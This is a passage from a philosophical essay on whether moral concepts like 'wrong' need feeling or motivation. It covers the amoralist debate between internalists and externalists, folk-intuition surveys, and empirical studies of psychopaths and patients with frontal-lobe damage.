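Rationalists explain *wrong* in terms of reasons instead of feelings. On Michael Smith's account, as Jaffro presents it, an act is right if fully rational people would want us to do it in the circumstances. This still fits the basic equation, with a desire as the response and fully rational people as the subjects. But Tom doesn't need to feel disapproval or be fully rational to think about what such people would want.

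Jaffro doubts that appealing to these ideal people helps much. Suppose you hate your neighbour's garden dwarfs and want to say so, but believe that fully rational people would want you to keep quiet. They might want this because your neighbour has a right to put dwarfs in his own garden, or because he is so sensitive about them that he would be very upset. Each reason relies on a view about what matters morally, so you can't find out what ideal people would want without some moral thinking of your own.

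Jaffro's main objection is that a moral response isn't a response in the same sense as seeing a colour. Suppose you take a red shirt out of a shop to check its colour in daylight. If you then say it is green, either something is wrong with your eyes or you are pretending. You can't give reasons for seeing it as green, and nobody could argue you into it. A painter could teach you to call the shirt "alizarin crimson", but you could already see its colour. By contrast, you can know the facts about an act, think carefully and approve of it, and then hear an argument that rightly changes your mind. Jaffro concludes that argument is part of responding to a moral question, whereas going into daylight only prepares you to see the shirt's colour.

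Jaffro allows that aesthetic values may be closer to colours, because aesthetic criticism mainly aims to refine people's taste. That would make *delicious* and *funny* more like *red* than *wrong* is. McDowell accepts part of this contrast. He thinks that trying to persuade someone that a joke is funny is usually self-defeating, whereas moral thought can aim at truth only if we can distinguish giving people reasons from manipulating them. McDowell and Jaffro therefore disagree less than the colour comparison suggests.

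Some other differences between colour and value also concern reasons. In *Moral Values, Secondary Qualities, and Paint*, Millgram points out that a coat of paint can turn a red thing green, and asks what the equivalent would be for values. Making a cruel act kind would require changing what someone did or why, whereas painting a chair needn't change anything else that matters about it.

It is also harder to notice that you have lost your moral sense than that you have lost your colour vision. Blackburn observes that you would know at once if your colour vision failed, but people who become corrupt usually can't tell and think everyone else is too fussy. Nordby accepted other people's word that he was missing something, while a morally insensitive person may see no reason to.

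A sentimentalist can accept all this and say that arguments change our moral judgements by changing what we are disposed to feel. Jaffro quotes Allan Gibbard's remark that feelings respond to judgements in a way that colour experience doesn't. Jaffro's objection still shows that much of what we do with the concept *wrong* is reasoning, which Tom may be able to follow, but it doesn't prove that the concept can be grasped without feeling.

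### Between red and delicious

Ordinary speech gives some idea of whether *wrong* is more like *red* or *delicious*. "The tomatoes in the fridge are red, though I haven't seen them" sounds fine. "The soup is delicious, though I haven't tasted it" sounds odd, and most people would say instead that the soup is *supposed* to be delicious. "The fraud was wrong, though it left me cold" sounds fine. In this respect *wrong* is like *red*, because a speaker can apply it to something without having reacted to it.

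Eleanor's reliance on her friend suggested, though, that we expect someone who calls an act wrong to have some understanding of why it is wrong, much as we expect someone who calls soup delicious to have tasted it. Tom can't taste the soup if he has no sense of taste, but a lack of moral feeling doesn't obviously stop him from understanding why an act is wrong.

*Wrong* may still be like *funny* in one way. It is hard to say what blame is without mentioning wrongdoing, so it may be that neither idea comes first and Tom would have to learn them together. But blaming someone involves more than feeling angry. People also ask for an explanation, accept or reject an excuse, and demand an apology. Tom could do all of these for good reasons while feeling nothing, whereas nobody can find a joke funny, in the ordinary sense, without being at all amused.

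So *wrong* seems closer to *red* than to *delicious* in what each person needs in order to grasp it. Tom needs to understand what deserves blame, which is more than knowing whom people blame, but he may not need to feel blame himself. It is harder to say whether a community of only Toms could have come up with the concept. Sentimentalists would say it couldn't, because nobody there would ever have minded what anyone did. A rationalist could reply that its members might still have asked one another to justify their actions.

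## The amoralist: moral words without motivation

Tom may not need to feel blame to grasp *wrong*, but someone who judges that stealing is wrong is usually somewhat reluctant to steal, or at least wishes they were. Suppose Tom gets all ten cards right and can explain each verdict, but what he says about right and wrong has no effect on what he wants or does. Philosophers call someone like this an amoralist, and disagree about whether such a person makes moral judgements or only appears to.

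Internalists hold that a moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation with it, while externalists hold that it usually does but need not. Both sides accept the observation behind the dispute, which *Ethical Judgment and Motivation* (Faraci and McPherson 2016) illustrates with an example from Michael Smith. You convince Smith that he ought to give to famine relief. When a charity collector then comes to the door, you expect Smith to give. If he doesn't, you will suppose that he has changed his mind or that his will has failed. You would be much less puzzled by his refusal if you had only convinced him that giving was good manners.

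Internalists think we expect Smith to give because of what a moral judgement is. An externalist can say we expect it because nearly everyone wants to do what is right, and that a person could make the judgement without having this desire.

Lenman defends internalism but requires only that a moral judgement come with some relevant desire, however weak. Someone who thinks swearing is wrong might swear all day but bring up their children not to, or vote for the No Swearing Party. A depressed person who can't face doing what she thinks she ought to do may at least want to want to do it. Neither of them is an amoralist. Smith's version says that people who judge an act right either have some motivation to do it or are practically irrational, which makes an explicit exception for depression and weakness of will.

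The dispute affects what kind of mental state a moral judgement could be. Smith (2023), in *The Refined Moral Problem*, sets out three claims that are each plausible but seem inconsistent. In slightly simplified form, they are:

1. A moral judgement expresses a belief about an objective fact.
2. Someone who judges that it is right to do something has, other things being equal, some motivation to do it.
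3. What motivates people is always a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it.

The third claim relies on a sharp difference between beliefs and desires, which Faraci and McPherson explain with Elizabeth Anscombe's story of a shopper and a detective. The shopper writes "butter" on his list and puts butter in his trolley to match. The detective following him sees the butter and writes "butter" on her list to match. Desires work like the shopper's list and beliefs like the detective's. If moral judgements are beliefs, it is hard to see how they could motivate anyone by themselves. Some internalists conclude that moral judgements are more like desires. Externalists can keep the first and third claims by rejecting the second, and the amoralist is their main evidence against it.

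### Brink's amoralist and Hare's answer

David Brink made this argument in his 1989 book *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics*. Internalists say that moral judgement without motivation is impossible, so a single possible amoralist would prove them wrong. Brink thinks we can easily conceive of one, and that some people, such as psychopaths, may actually be amoralists.

R. M. Hare had suggested in 1952 how an internalist could describe such people. We sometimes put a word in inverted commas to show that we are reporting how others use it. A traveller might write that "justice" in a certain town involves public beatings, without thinking that the beatings are just. Similarly, when the amoralist says that stealing is wrong, he may mean only that people call it "wrong". That would be a claim about society, which he could believe without caring about stealing.

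Brink complains that this answer doesn't take the amoralist seriously enough. Brink's amoralist isn't reporting other people's opinions, and may even disagree with them. Suppose everyone around Tom thinks eating meat is fine, and Tom says they are all mistaken. He can't just mean that people call it "wrong", because he knows they don't.

Lenman replies that an atheist may believe, perhaps correctly, that he interprets the Bible better than Christians do. Tom could likewise think that his neighbours have misapplied their own principles against cruelty. But an interpreter can stray only so far. If I say that the gods are a gang of malevolent tadpoles, you can take this as my own strange religion, but not as an interpretation of St Paul. Lenman predicts that unusual moral claims will stop making sense sooner when they come from an amoralist than when they come from someone who lives by them.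 If Tom said that it was wrong to own a blue hat but didn't mind at all who owned one, we would have little idea what he meant.

This is a good reply to mild disagreement, but it assumes that Tom's remarks about meat are interpretations of his neighbours' morality. Brink would deny that. Lenman answers that we can't just insist that a real moral judgement without motivation is conceivable, because that is what's in dispute. An externalist could say the same to an internalist who insists that it's inconceivable.

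### Colour words without colour experience

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith uses a case very like that of the blind expert to show why the argument gets stuck. It goes roughly as follows:

1. A woman who has been blind from birth applies colour words to the same things as sighted people do. A machine lets her feel through her skin which way a surface reflects light, so the properties that explain her use of the words are the ones that explain everyone else's.
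2. Everybody agrees that she uses the words reliably. She may even make fewer mistakes than sighted people.
3. People still disagree about whether she has mastered the words. Some think that mastery requires the ability to have colour experiences, and others think that reliable use is enough.
4. Those who think it is enough can't win by pointing out how reliable she is, because their opponents have already accepted that.
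5. The amoralist applies "right" and "wrong" reliably, and the properties that explain his use may be the ones that explain ours. Internalists can accept this too, and say that mastery of moral words also requires suitable motivation.

So the amoralist's reliability can't show that he makes moral judgements. Smith thinks that amoralists "try to make moral judgements but fail" (quoted in Bromwich).

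The analogy doesn't show that Smith is right about this. Someone who thinks the blind woman has the concept *red*, and lacks only knowledge of how red looks, could accept every step of the analogy and conclude that the amoralist probably has the concept *wrong*.

The two cases also differ in a way that may favour the externalist. We normally see a tomato before we judge that it is red, and seeing it gives us our reason for the judgement, whereas motivation normally follows the judgement that an act is wrong. If you have never had the usual evidence for a kind of judgement, people may reasonably wonder whether you know what you are judging. It is less obvious that what you fail to do afterwards should raise the same doubt. An internalist can reply that understanding sometimes depends on what follows a judgement, since someone who accepted "p and q" but saw no reason to accept "p" would not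 understand "and".

### Eugenie and Patrick

One externalist strategy is to start with someone who clearly makes genuine moral judgements and then remove the motivation to act on them. Bromwich retells an example that Richard Joyce took from the Marquis de Sade. Eugenie is a well-brought-up girl with a keen moral sense until a group of libertines corrupts her. Afterwards she still calls charity good and debauchery wicked, and she seems to mean what she always did by those words, but now the wicked things attract her and the good ones repel her.

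Bromwich reports that many philosophers find it hard to believe that anyone could desire evil for its own sake. But the example works as well if Eugenie merely stops caring. She is then like a person who goes blind at thirty and keeps the concept *red*. Her case is harder for internalists than Tom's, because they must say that she loses the ability to make moral judgements when her desires change, even if she notices no change in what she thinks. It is less useful to an externalist who wants to show that someone could acquire moral concepts without ever having cared.

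Sigrún Svavarsdóttir tries to get past the clash of intuitions by asking how we should explain someone's behaviour. In her example, Virginia has risked her social position to help a politically persecuted stranger. She asks Patrick to help another such stranger, which would require almost no sacrifice from him. Patrick agrees that he is morally obliged to help and that the injustice is enormous, but says he can't be bothered. He later shows no regret.

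Patrick may be insincere, he may have some motivation that a stronger desire outweighs, or he may not care, even though he sincerely judges that he ought to help. Internalists must rule out the last explanation before learning anything more about him. Svavarsdóttir argues that anyone who rules out a reasonable explanation in advance must give an argument for doing so.

Bromwich answers with Patrick's twin sister, Patricia, who agrees that she ought to help and then does. An internalist can explain this by her judgement, either alone or together with a separate desire to be moral. This time it is the externalist who rules out an explanation in advance, because externalists have to deny that her judgement necessarily motivated her.

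The two cases don't seem quite parallel, though. An externalist can accept that Patricia's judgement moved her and deny only that it had to. Watching her help could never show that it had to, but learning more about Patrick could in principle make the explanation that internalists rule out look like the best one.

Smith also has an argument for internalism that doesn't depend on intuitions about amoralists. When a good person changes their mind about what is right, their motivation reliably changes too. If I am a good person and you convince me that I ought to vote for the party I have always opposed, I will come to want to vote for it. An internalist can say that the new motivation comes with the new judgement, but an externalist seems to have to explain it by a general desire to do whatever is right. Smith finds this an unattractive picture of goodness, because good people care directly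 about their friends and about fairness, not just about doing whatever is right.

Externalists reply that a good person can care both about doing what is right and about particular things, such as other people's welfare. It doesn't seem cold or odd for an undecided voter to want above all to vote the right way, or for someone to give money to victims of a disease they had never thought about because a friend persuaded them that they ought to. Smith's argument may show that a person with *only* the general desire to do what is right would be missing something, but externalists don't have to describe good people that way.

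### Sorting acts and understanding them

Bromwich thinks that examples like Patrick and Eugenie rely on an unstated assumption about understanding. We accept that these people make genuine moral judgements because they apply moral words to the right acts. But a person can apply a concept to the right things without understanding it, as Albert does when he identifies every sofa correctly but believes that sofas are works of art. So an internalist can accept everything plausible about the amoralist and still deny that he understands what he says. This argument doesn't assume internalism, since the sofa example has nothing to do with morality.

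Albert is not much like Tom, however, because he says bizarre things about sofas, whereas everything Tom says about morality may be sensible. An amoralist could even teach a course in moral philosophy and be excellent at drawing distinctions and finding counterexamples. By Burge's standard, he would understand *wrong* better than most people who care about morality.

Bromwich recognises the difference, but says that Tom's missing motivation could still be a sign that he hasn't made a moral judgement. An internalist might think that moral judgements are a kind of desire, or a special kind of belief that motivates by itself. On either theory, Tom can't make a moral judgement and feel no motivation. Neither theory simply restates internalism, so an internalist who appeals to one isn't arguing in a circle. But someone who accepts neither has no reason yet to think that Tom fails to understand.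 Bromwich claims only that the amoralist doesn't refute internalism or shift the burden of proof, and the sofa example supports no more than that.

### If everyone were an amoralist

Lenman asks what would happen if everyone were an amoralist. If each of them used "good" to mean "what other people call good", they would mean "what other people call what other people call good", and so on without end.

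Suppose Tom lives on an island with one other amoralist, Vera. By "wrong", Tom means "what Vera calls wrong", and Vera means "what Tom calls wrong". If they both call theft wrong, they are both correct, but they are also correct if neither does. The same is true of whistling, so nothing about theft or whistling could make one answer better than the other. If Ines lived there too, and they both meant "what Ines calls wrong", the question of whether theft is wrong would have an answer.

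Lenman compares this to a competition in which people rank photographs of women by beauty, and the correct ranking is the one most entrants choose. Each entrant has to guess what the others will guess. People can do this because they already know what people ordinarily find beautiful. But if this competition were the only thing anybody ever did with the word "beauty", entrants would have no idea how to begin.

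Lenman also imagines a whole planet called Amorality, whose scientists are much better than we are at discovering moral facts. They work in university morality departments and publish their findings, which interest them the way remote galaxies interest astronomers. These findings never change what anyone on the planet wants or does. Lenman thinks this story is preposterous, and that it shouldn't be if externalism is true.

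An externalist can object that the scientists needn't mean "what other people call good" and might instead be investigating some definite property, such as promoting welfare. Lenman replies that they can use the word "good" for that property, as Humpty Dumpty would, but that this doesn't explain why that property would be what our moral philosophers argue about.

Alternatively, the externalist could say that moral goodness is closely connected to human flourishing, and that creatures like us could hardly be indifferent to it once we knew what it was. This would explain why a planet of amoralists seems absurd. But a single person who knew the moral facts and didn't care would then seem just as absurd, and the externalist could no longer appeal to the amoralist. So Lenman's challenge is to explain why a planet of amoralists is harder to imagine than a single amoralist.

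A single amoralist among ordinary speakers avoids the regress. Tom's neighbours use "wrong" without referring to anybody's use of it, so even if he means "what they call wrong", his words have a definite content. Lenman agrees, and compares the amoralist to a parasite, which needs a host to live. He concludes that the amoralist makes no genuine moral judgements.

That conclusion needs a further step, because Tom could depend on other speakers in two ways. He could use "wrong" to mean "what people call wrong", or he could use it deferentially, as Putnam used "elm". If he uses it deferentially, he is talking about the act itself, and he can even say that all his neighbours are mistaken about it. Deferential use also needs somebody who doesn't defer, so a planet of people like Tom would still be impossible. The regress therefore gives a good reason to think that *some* people must use moral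 words more directly, perhaps in a way that involves caring, but no reason to think that everyone who makes a moral judgement must.

Some philosophers have adopted roughly this position. In *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, Strandberg and Björklund call it communal internalism. On this view, anyone who makes a moral judgement must belong to a society in which such judgements *generally* come with motivation. This meets Lenman's challenge because it allows for one amoralist but not a planet of them.

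### Two ways of believing that an act is right

Frank Jackson, who invented Mary, and Philip Pettit offer a different way to give each side part of what it wants. They start from what ordinary people take for granted about morality, which they divide into three groups of claims (Jackson and Pettit 2023, *Moral Functionalism*). The first group goes from ordinary facts to moral ones, for example that killing is usually wrong. The second connects moral ideas with one another, for example that the best thing you could do is always permissible. The third connects moral beliefs with action, for example that people who believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to stop.

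Jackson and Pettit think that moral words get their meanings from their places in this whole network. To define "right", they join all the claims into one long sentence and replace each moral word with a variable:

*y is right if and only if there are properties x₁, x₂ … xₙ that are related as the network says, and y has the one in the place of "right".*

No moral words are left on the right-hand side. Tom could therefore work out and believe that keeping a certain promise has the property in question, yet feel no inclination to keep it. This seems to vindicate externalism, even though the network includes claims about motivation.

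Van Roojen (1995) explains that Jackson and Pettit, in *Moral Functionalism and Moral Motivation*, dealt with this problem by distinguishing two ways a person can believe the same thing. You believe it intellectually if you have all the concepts in the definition and use them explicitly when you agree that the promise has the property. You believe it through your dispositions if you treat similar cases alike, regard fairer options as more likely to be right, and want and choose what is right over what is less right. Ideally a person would believe in both ways, but either is enough for belief.

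Few ordinary people have thought about the long definition, so presumably they believe in the second way. Internalists are right that this way of believing is connected with motivation by no accident, because desire is one of the dispositions that make it up. Tom believes in the intellectual way, so externalists are right that he has a moral belief. He is partly like Marianna, who believed nonphenomenally that the sky looked blue before she had the phenomenal belief that most people have.

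It isn't clear how many of the dispositions a person needs. Tom might treat similar cases alike and draw all the usual conclusions about fairness, and lack only the desire. He would then seem close to believing in the second way as well, and internalists and externalists could resume their argument about whether the desire is essential.

Jackson and Pettit also put less trust in deference to experts than Putnam's elm example suggests. Someone who barely knows what a TKO is can agree that a boxer lost on one, in the sense of being confident that he lost in whatever way boxing experts mean. But Jackson and Pettit think this person doesn't mean the same thing by "TKO" as the experts do, and that we want more than this kind of agreement about abortion or mercy killing. In their view, children learn moral words partly by learning what reactions to expect from people who apply them. Tom could learn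 that much, since a person can expect a reaction from others without having it.

### What ordinary speakers say about the unmoved

Philosophers on both sides often claim that ordinary speakers agree with them, so some have run surveys to check. In an early one, Shaun Nichols described a psychopathic criminal who says he knows that hurting people is wrong but doesn't care. Of 26 students, 85% said he really understood that it was wrong. When Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues put the same question to 93 people online, only 48% agreed (*Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, 2014).

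They also saw problems with the question. The criminal in the story could still have some motivation to avoid hurting people, and understanding that something is wrong may not be the same as believing it. So they wrote a new story about Anna, a woman who lacks compassion and empathy. She is choosing between two identical phones at the same price, but if she takes the one on the left, $20 will go to starving children. Anna thinks that not taking it would be a typical example of what she classifies as "morally wrong". This has no effect on her, and she tells the cashier that she doesn't care which phone she gets.

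In a second version, Anna classifies acts as "wrong" only because she thinks that most people in her society do, as in Hare's account of the amoralist. Between 75 and 88 people answered each question about each version:

| Does Anna … that it is wrong not to take the left phone? | Unmoved by her own classification | Follows other people's use of "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| understand | 76% yes | 51% yes |
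| believe | 46% yes | 45% yes |
| herself think | 49% yes | 20% yes |

Participants were much more willing to say that the first Anna understands than that she believes. Those who blamed her more were no more likely to say "she understands", so a wish to blame her doesn't seem to explain the answer. Björnsson and colleagues suggest instead that believing an act is wrong involves endorsing the thought in a way that understanding does not. *In the Thick of Moral Motivation* similarly distinguishes "thin" from "thick" belief, and concludes that the choice between internalism and externalism is a false one that comes from confusing these two kinds of belief.

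In the middle row, almost half the participants credited Anna with a belief even when she was only following other people's use of the word. This is a problem for externalists, because it means that participants' saying "she believes it" is poor evidence that she has made a moral judgement of her own. But the bottom row is a problem for Hare. If people saw every amoralist as making inverted-commas judgements, they should have given similar answers about the two versions of Anna, and they didn't. Many people apparently think that someone can be completely unmoved and still have a moral opinion of her own.

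Strandberg and Björklund found more support for externalism. They told 176 people, nearly all students, about a different Anna, who sees a television programme about a famine and has no motivation to give money, and asked whether she could think that she is morally required to give. Of those who answered, 76% said yes, and 79% did when the story added that she was mentally healthy. The figure was also 79% when she was depressed, but 60% when she was apathetic and 42% when she was a psychopath. The researchers suspect that people doubt whether psychopaths can make any moral judgements, perhaps because psychopaths lack empathy, and not just because they lack motivation.

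In a follow-up study, they described a society similar to the one on Lenman's planet, whose members classify some acts as morally required although none of them is ever motivated to do them. Eighty-one percent of participants said these people could still think the acts were morally required. This counts against Lenman's claim that the idea is obviously preposterous, and against communal internalism as an account of what people ordinarily mean.

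However, the wording may have made it easy to answer "yes". Björnsson and colleagues point out that "could it be the case" can mean just "for all we know". Participants who agree that such a society is possible also haven't had to explain what its members mean by "morally required", which was the question Lenman raised.

Professional philosophers are about as divided as the people who read about the phones. In a poll of 102 specialists that Björnsson and colleagues cite, 45 accepted or leaned towards internalism and 37 externalism. Smith used to think that opponents who analysed moral concepts differently must be wrong about their own concepts. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) still holds that moral judgement and motivation are necessarily connected in some way, but he no longer thinks he has to accuse his opponents of this mistake, because ordinary moral thinking may be more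 diverse than he had imagined.

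## Psychopaths and people with damaged emotional responses

Brink thought that psychopaths might be real amoralists. Psychopathy is a personality disorder that involves callousness, lying, impulsive behaviour, and a lack of empathy, guilt and remorse. Psychopaths grow up among ordinary speakers and use words such as "wrong" fluently, so they come close to having moral words without moral feelings. In prisons, clinicians usually measure psychopathy with the Psychopathy Checklist, which scores a person out of 40 based on an interview and official records. Many studies instead give questionnaires to students or other members of the public, because psychopathic traits seem to vary by degree across the population.

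The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose 1941 book *The Mask of Sanity* shaped the modern diagnosis of psychopathy, compared psychopaths to colour-blind people. Sackris, in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, quotes Cleckley's account of a patient who had no interest in other people's joys or tragedies: "It is as though he were colorblind, despite his sharp intelligence". Cleckley thought the man could glibly claim to understand such things and would never realise that he didn't. But if he said all the right things, other people would need some way to tell that he didn't understand.

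Adults who injure part of the frontal lobes can also lose much of their emotional response to other people. They learned moral words before the injury, so they are like someone who goes blind at thirty. Psychopathic traits usually appear in childhood, which makes psychopaths more like people with very poor sight from birth.

### Rules that a teacher can change

Most children think it would be all right to talk in class without raising your hand if the teacher allowed it, but that it would be wrong to hit another pupil whatever the teacher said. According to Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, children as young as three distinguish in this way between conventional rules, which an authority can lift, and moral rules, which it can't. People also tend to think breaking a moral rule is more serious, and to explain why it is wrong by mentioning the harm to a victim.

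In 1995 James Blair put questions like these to ten psychopaths and ten other patients in secure hospitals. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* notes that he recruited people legally classed as having "psychopathic disorder". The other patients generally distinguished moral rules from conventional ones, but the psychopaths generally didn't. The psychopaths were also less likely to mention a victim's pain when they explained why an act was wrong.

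To explain this, Blair suggested that people react to signs of distress much as many animals react when an opponent signals submission, by stopping their attack. On his theory, a child with this reaction comes to see hitting as bad in itself, while a child without it learns only that hitting is against the rules, like talking in class.

If so, psychopaths should think that hitting is fine when the teacher allows it. Blair's psychopaths made the opposite mistake and said that talking in class would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. Blair suspected that they wanted to seem reformed so that the hospital would release them. Levy points out that their answers could equally mean that they regard every rule as moral. In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser add that young psychopaths tend to call most acts permissible. They say it isn't clear why a lack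 of emotion would have opposite effects at different ages.

Even someone who clearly failed this task might have the concept of *wrong*, because the supposed marks of a moral rule don't always go together. In Levy's examples, the rule against punching people is a moral one, but boxers can give up their right not to be punched, and pinching someone is less serious than blocking the entrance to a motorway at rush hour.

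### Told that half the acts are wrong

In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni and colleagues gave 109 prisoners a list of acts and asked them to pick out the ones that would be wrong even without a rule against them. They told the prisoners that exactly half the acts were of this kind, which removed the incentive to condemn everything. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did. Levy reports that intelligence accounted for 54% of the variation, but that prisoners with higher scores on the emotional part of the checklist did worse.

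Aharoni and colleagues conclude that there isn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong. Levy objects that they changed the question. Blair asked people for their own views, but Aharoni and colleagues told participants that half the acts were wrong, so the task became working out which half other people would choose. An anthropologist could do this for a society whose morality she rejects. Tom does the same when he picks out the four cards that other people condemned, and it would be even easier if someone told him there were four.

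The prisoners may have consulted their own moral views, but we can't tell from a good score whether they did. Blair's version has a similar problem, since a patient who hopes for release also has reason to say what he thinks the staff want to hear. Levy predicts that psychopaths who had nothing to gain and were asked the right questions would say that some moral rules don't apply to them at all. If so, they would lack moral *beliefs* in the ordinary sense, and we could say this without assuming that moral beliefs must motivate people.

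### Saying what you would do

Cima and colleagues tested 14 psychopaths and 23 other offenders at a Dutch forensic hospital, along with 35 men who had no convictions. They used 21 dilemmas in which harming someone would bring some benefit, usually to other people. Some involved impersonal harm, such as flipping a switch to send a runaway trolley towards one person instead of five. Others involved personal harm, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley.

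All three groups accepted the impersonal harms more often than the personal ones, with no significant differences between the groups. Yet the psychopaths were the only group without a significant rise in the stress hormone cortisol during a separate stressful test. Cima and colleagues conclude that people don't need normal emotional responses to make moral judgements of this kind.

However, the researchers asked "Would you …?", which is about what a person would do, not about what is right. A separate questionnaire asked how important it is to keep promises and not to steal, and again the groups didn't differ significantly. With only 14 psychopaths, the study could also have missed a real difference. On 8 of the 11 dilemmas in which a personal harm would benefit others, the psychopaths said yes more often on average than the other groups, but the answers varied too much to draw a conclusion.

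Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, gave 102 French students a set of moral dilemmas. In one, deadly fumes are about to reach 53 hospital patients, and you can divert the fumes to a room where one patient is sleeping. The students said whether this would be acceptable and whether they would do it. Those with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would sacrifice one person to save many, but no more likely to call it acceptable.

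Tassy and colleagues suggest that this explains why earlier studies disagreed, because psychopaths seemed normal only when researchers asked for a judgement. They give Cima's study as the example, but Cima's description of the method contradicts them. Their result is also fragile, because the link with choice was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). They analysed the two questions separately, so the links with choice and with judgement may not differ. Even if they do, someone who would divert the fumes isn't necessarily ignoring a moral judgement, since many people think it would be right to divert them.

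This is a general problem with such dilemmas. A person may say yes because they want to save as many people as possible or because they don't much mind killing someone. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) reviews studies that separate these motives with four versions of each story. In one story, you run a hospital and could stop a virus by giving an infected student a medicine that will kill her. The virus is deadly to children and old people in one version, but only causes stomach cramps in another. In the remaining two versions, the student will die unless you take her out of quarantine, so following the moral norm means acting rather than refraining.

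Someone who cares about consequences will answer differently when the virus is deadly, and someone who cares about norms will answer differently when the norm requires action. Gawronski and Ng combined the available studies and found that people with higher psychopathy scores were much less sensitive to norms (a correlation of −0.45) and slightly less sensitive to consequences (−0.15). Their willingness to sacrifice people therefore doesn't seem to come from concern for the greater good.

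These results conflict with a 2020 review by Larsen and colleagues, who found no consistent, well-replicated evidence that psychopaths have impaired moral judgement. One objection, from a reply reposted on the blog Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care (2022), is that the review covered only the older kind of dilemma study. But most of the newer studies tested students or online workers, not prisoners.

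Total scores may also hide differences between people. *Rational, emotional, or both?* found that some components of the Psychopathy Checklist had opposite relationships with moral decisions. Gawronski and Ng report that callousness and manipulativeness matter more for sensitivity to norms than impulsiveness or a history of crime do.

### Accidents and threats

Psychopaths may judge most acts as other people do and differ only where a judgement depends on imagining what the victim feels. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012), in *Psychopathy Increases Perceived Moral Permissibility of Accidents*, asked 20 psychopathic prisoners and 25 others about deliberate, attempted and accidental harm. The psychopaths judged only the accidents more leniently. Perhaps the injury affected them less, so they focused more on the fact that nobody meant any harm. That isn't obviously a mistake, since many of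 us think we should blame people less for accidents than we feel inclined to.

Frightening someone deliberately is a clearer case. In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (2015), Cardinale and Marsh first had 40 people rate how acceptable it would be to say various things to someone. People with more psychopathic traits were more accepting of threats such as "You better watch your back" (a correlation of 0.35). Psychopathic traits were not significantly related to how much moral importance participants gave to harm in general.

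Specific threats and general principles are hard to compare, so Cardinale and Marsh then wrote eight stories, each in four versions that differed only in whether the victim was physically hurt, frightened, both or neither. Psychopathic traits again affected judgements about causing fear but made little difference to judgements about physical harm. In a third study, people who were more accepting of causing fear were more likely to use aggression to get what they wanted. The first two samples were small, and the participants came from a university and the surrounding area, so it isn't clear that prisoners would answer the same way.

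One reason for the difference may be that everyone learns a rule against hitting people, but there is no simple rule about which remarks are too frightening. To judge a remark, we may have to imagine hearing it ourselves. In the first study, people with more psychopathic traits were less likely to say that the threats would frighten them. Cardinale and Marsh quote a psychopathic sex offender who knew that his victims were frightened but didn't understand it: "I've been frightened myself, and it wasn't unpleasant".

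This man knew, or thought he knew, about fear from his own experience, but he seems to have lacked what makes fear bad for most people, and therefore part of the reason not to cause it. The patients who feel no pain had a similar difficulty when they watched silent clips of injuries, but they could still rely on their experience of other kinds of suffering. In both cases the missing response is an ordinary one that victims have, not a special feeling of moral disapproval.

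### What you accept and what society accepts

When Hare's amoralist calls an act "wrong", he means only that other people call it that. If psychopaths use moral words this way, they should give the same answer whether we ask what they think or what society thinks.

*Psychopathy and Moral Dilemma Judgments* comes close to testing this. Gawronski and Ng explain that online workers read dilemmas like the one about the virus. Some said whether they personally found the act acceptable, and others said whether society would. If people with high psychopathy scores know society's standards but don't share them, psychopathy scores should correlate only with the personal answers.

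The results were mixed. People with high scores were less sensitive to norms than other people, whether they answered for themselves or for society. They differed in sensitivity to consequences mainly when they judged what society accepts. They were generally more willing to act, but only when they answered for themselves.

The last result counts against the inverted-commas account, because people with high scores weren't just repeating what they took society's view to be. Hare could reply that "I find it acceptable" may mean only "I wouldn't mind", which isn't a moral judgement. The result for norms is a problem for the view that psychopaths know society's morality perfectly well and ignore it. Tom's list recorded other people's verdicts accurately, but people with high scores seem to have a less accurate idea of them.

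This needn't conflict with Aharoni's findings. Everyone has heard that hitting people is wrong, but few people have heard what society thinks about giving a student a fatal medicine to stop a virus, so we have to work out what others would say. We may start from what we think ourselves, so people with high scores may expect society to be as permissive as they are. Similarly, memorising colours didn't help Nordby with a scarf that nobody had described to him.

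### Losing the response in adulthood

In 2003 the philosopher Adina Roskies argued that internalism has counterexamples in people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes. The best-known patient, EVR, had an operation for a brain tumour at 35. Afterwards he was still highly intelligent and did well on tests of moral reasoning, but he lost his job, went bankrupt and divorced twice. Most people's palms sweat slightly when they see a disturbing picture, but patients like EVR often lack this response.

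Roskies argues that these patients still make moral judgements, because they learned moral words normally and still use them and reason with them correctly. But their behaviour and their missing skin responses suggest that the judgements no longer motivate them. They are a real-life version of Eugenie, who kept her moral opinions after she stopped caring. Smith could reply that they are practically irrational, which his version of internalism allows for, but Roskies thinks this makes internalism too weak to be interesting.

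Michael Cholbi replied that we normally learn what people believe from what they do as well as from what they say. He doubts that we should trust a patient's words over his conduct if the patient says he ought to keep a promise but shows no sign of caring whether he does. Cholbi doesn't have to assume that moral beliefs always motivate people, but a critic might say that conduct counts so heavily against a moral belief only if such beliefs always motivate.

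Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine question whether the patients lack moral motivation. They point out that the tests mostly concern imaginary situations, whereas internalism is about a person's judgements of what he himself ought to do now. The patients are also bad at practical decisions in general. EVR's choices ruined his own life, but nobody would conclude from his bankruptcy that he didn't want to be solvent. A patient can also lack a skin response without lacking the desire to act.

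Their moral judgements may not be quite normal, though. Cima and colleagues report that such patients judge impersonal harms as other people do, but are more willing to accept personal harms that bring large benefits to others. So the injury seems to affect some of the judgements that must be intact for Roskies's argument to work.

Damage in early childhood appears to have wider effects. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had injured this part of the brain before they were 16 months old. Unlike people injured as adults, they reasoned poorly about moral questions. People may therefore need certain emotional responses to acquire moral concepts but not to keep them. But the study covered only two patients, and their injuries may have interfered with learning in other ways.

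### Sorting, reasons and motives

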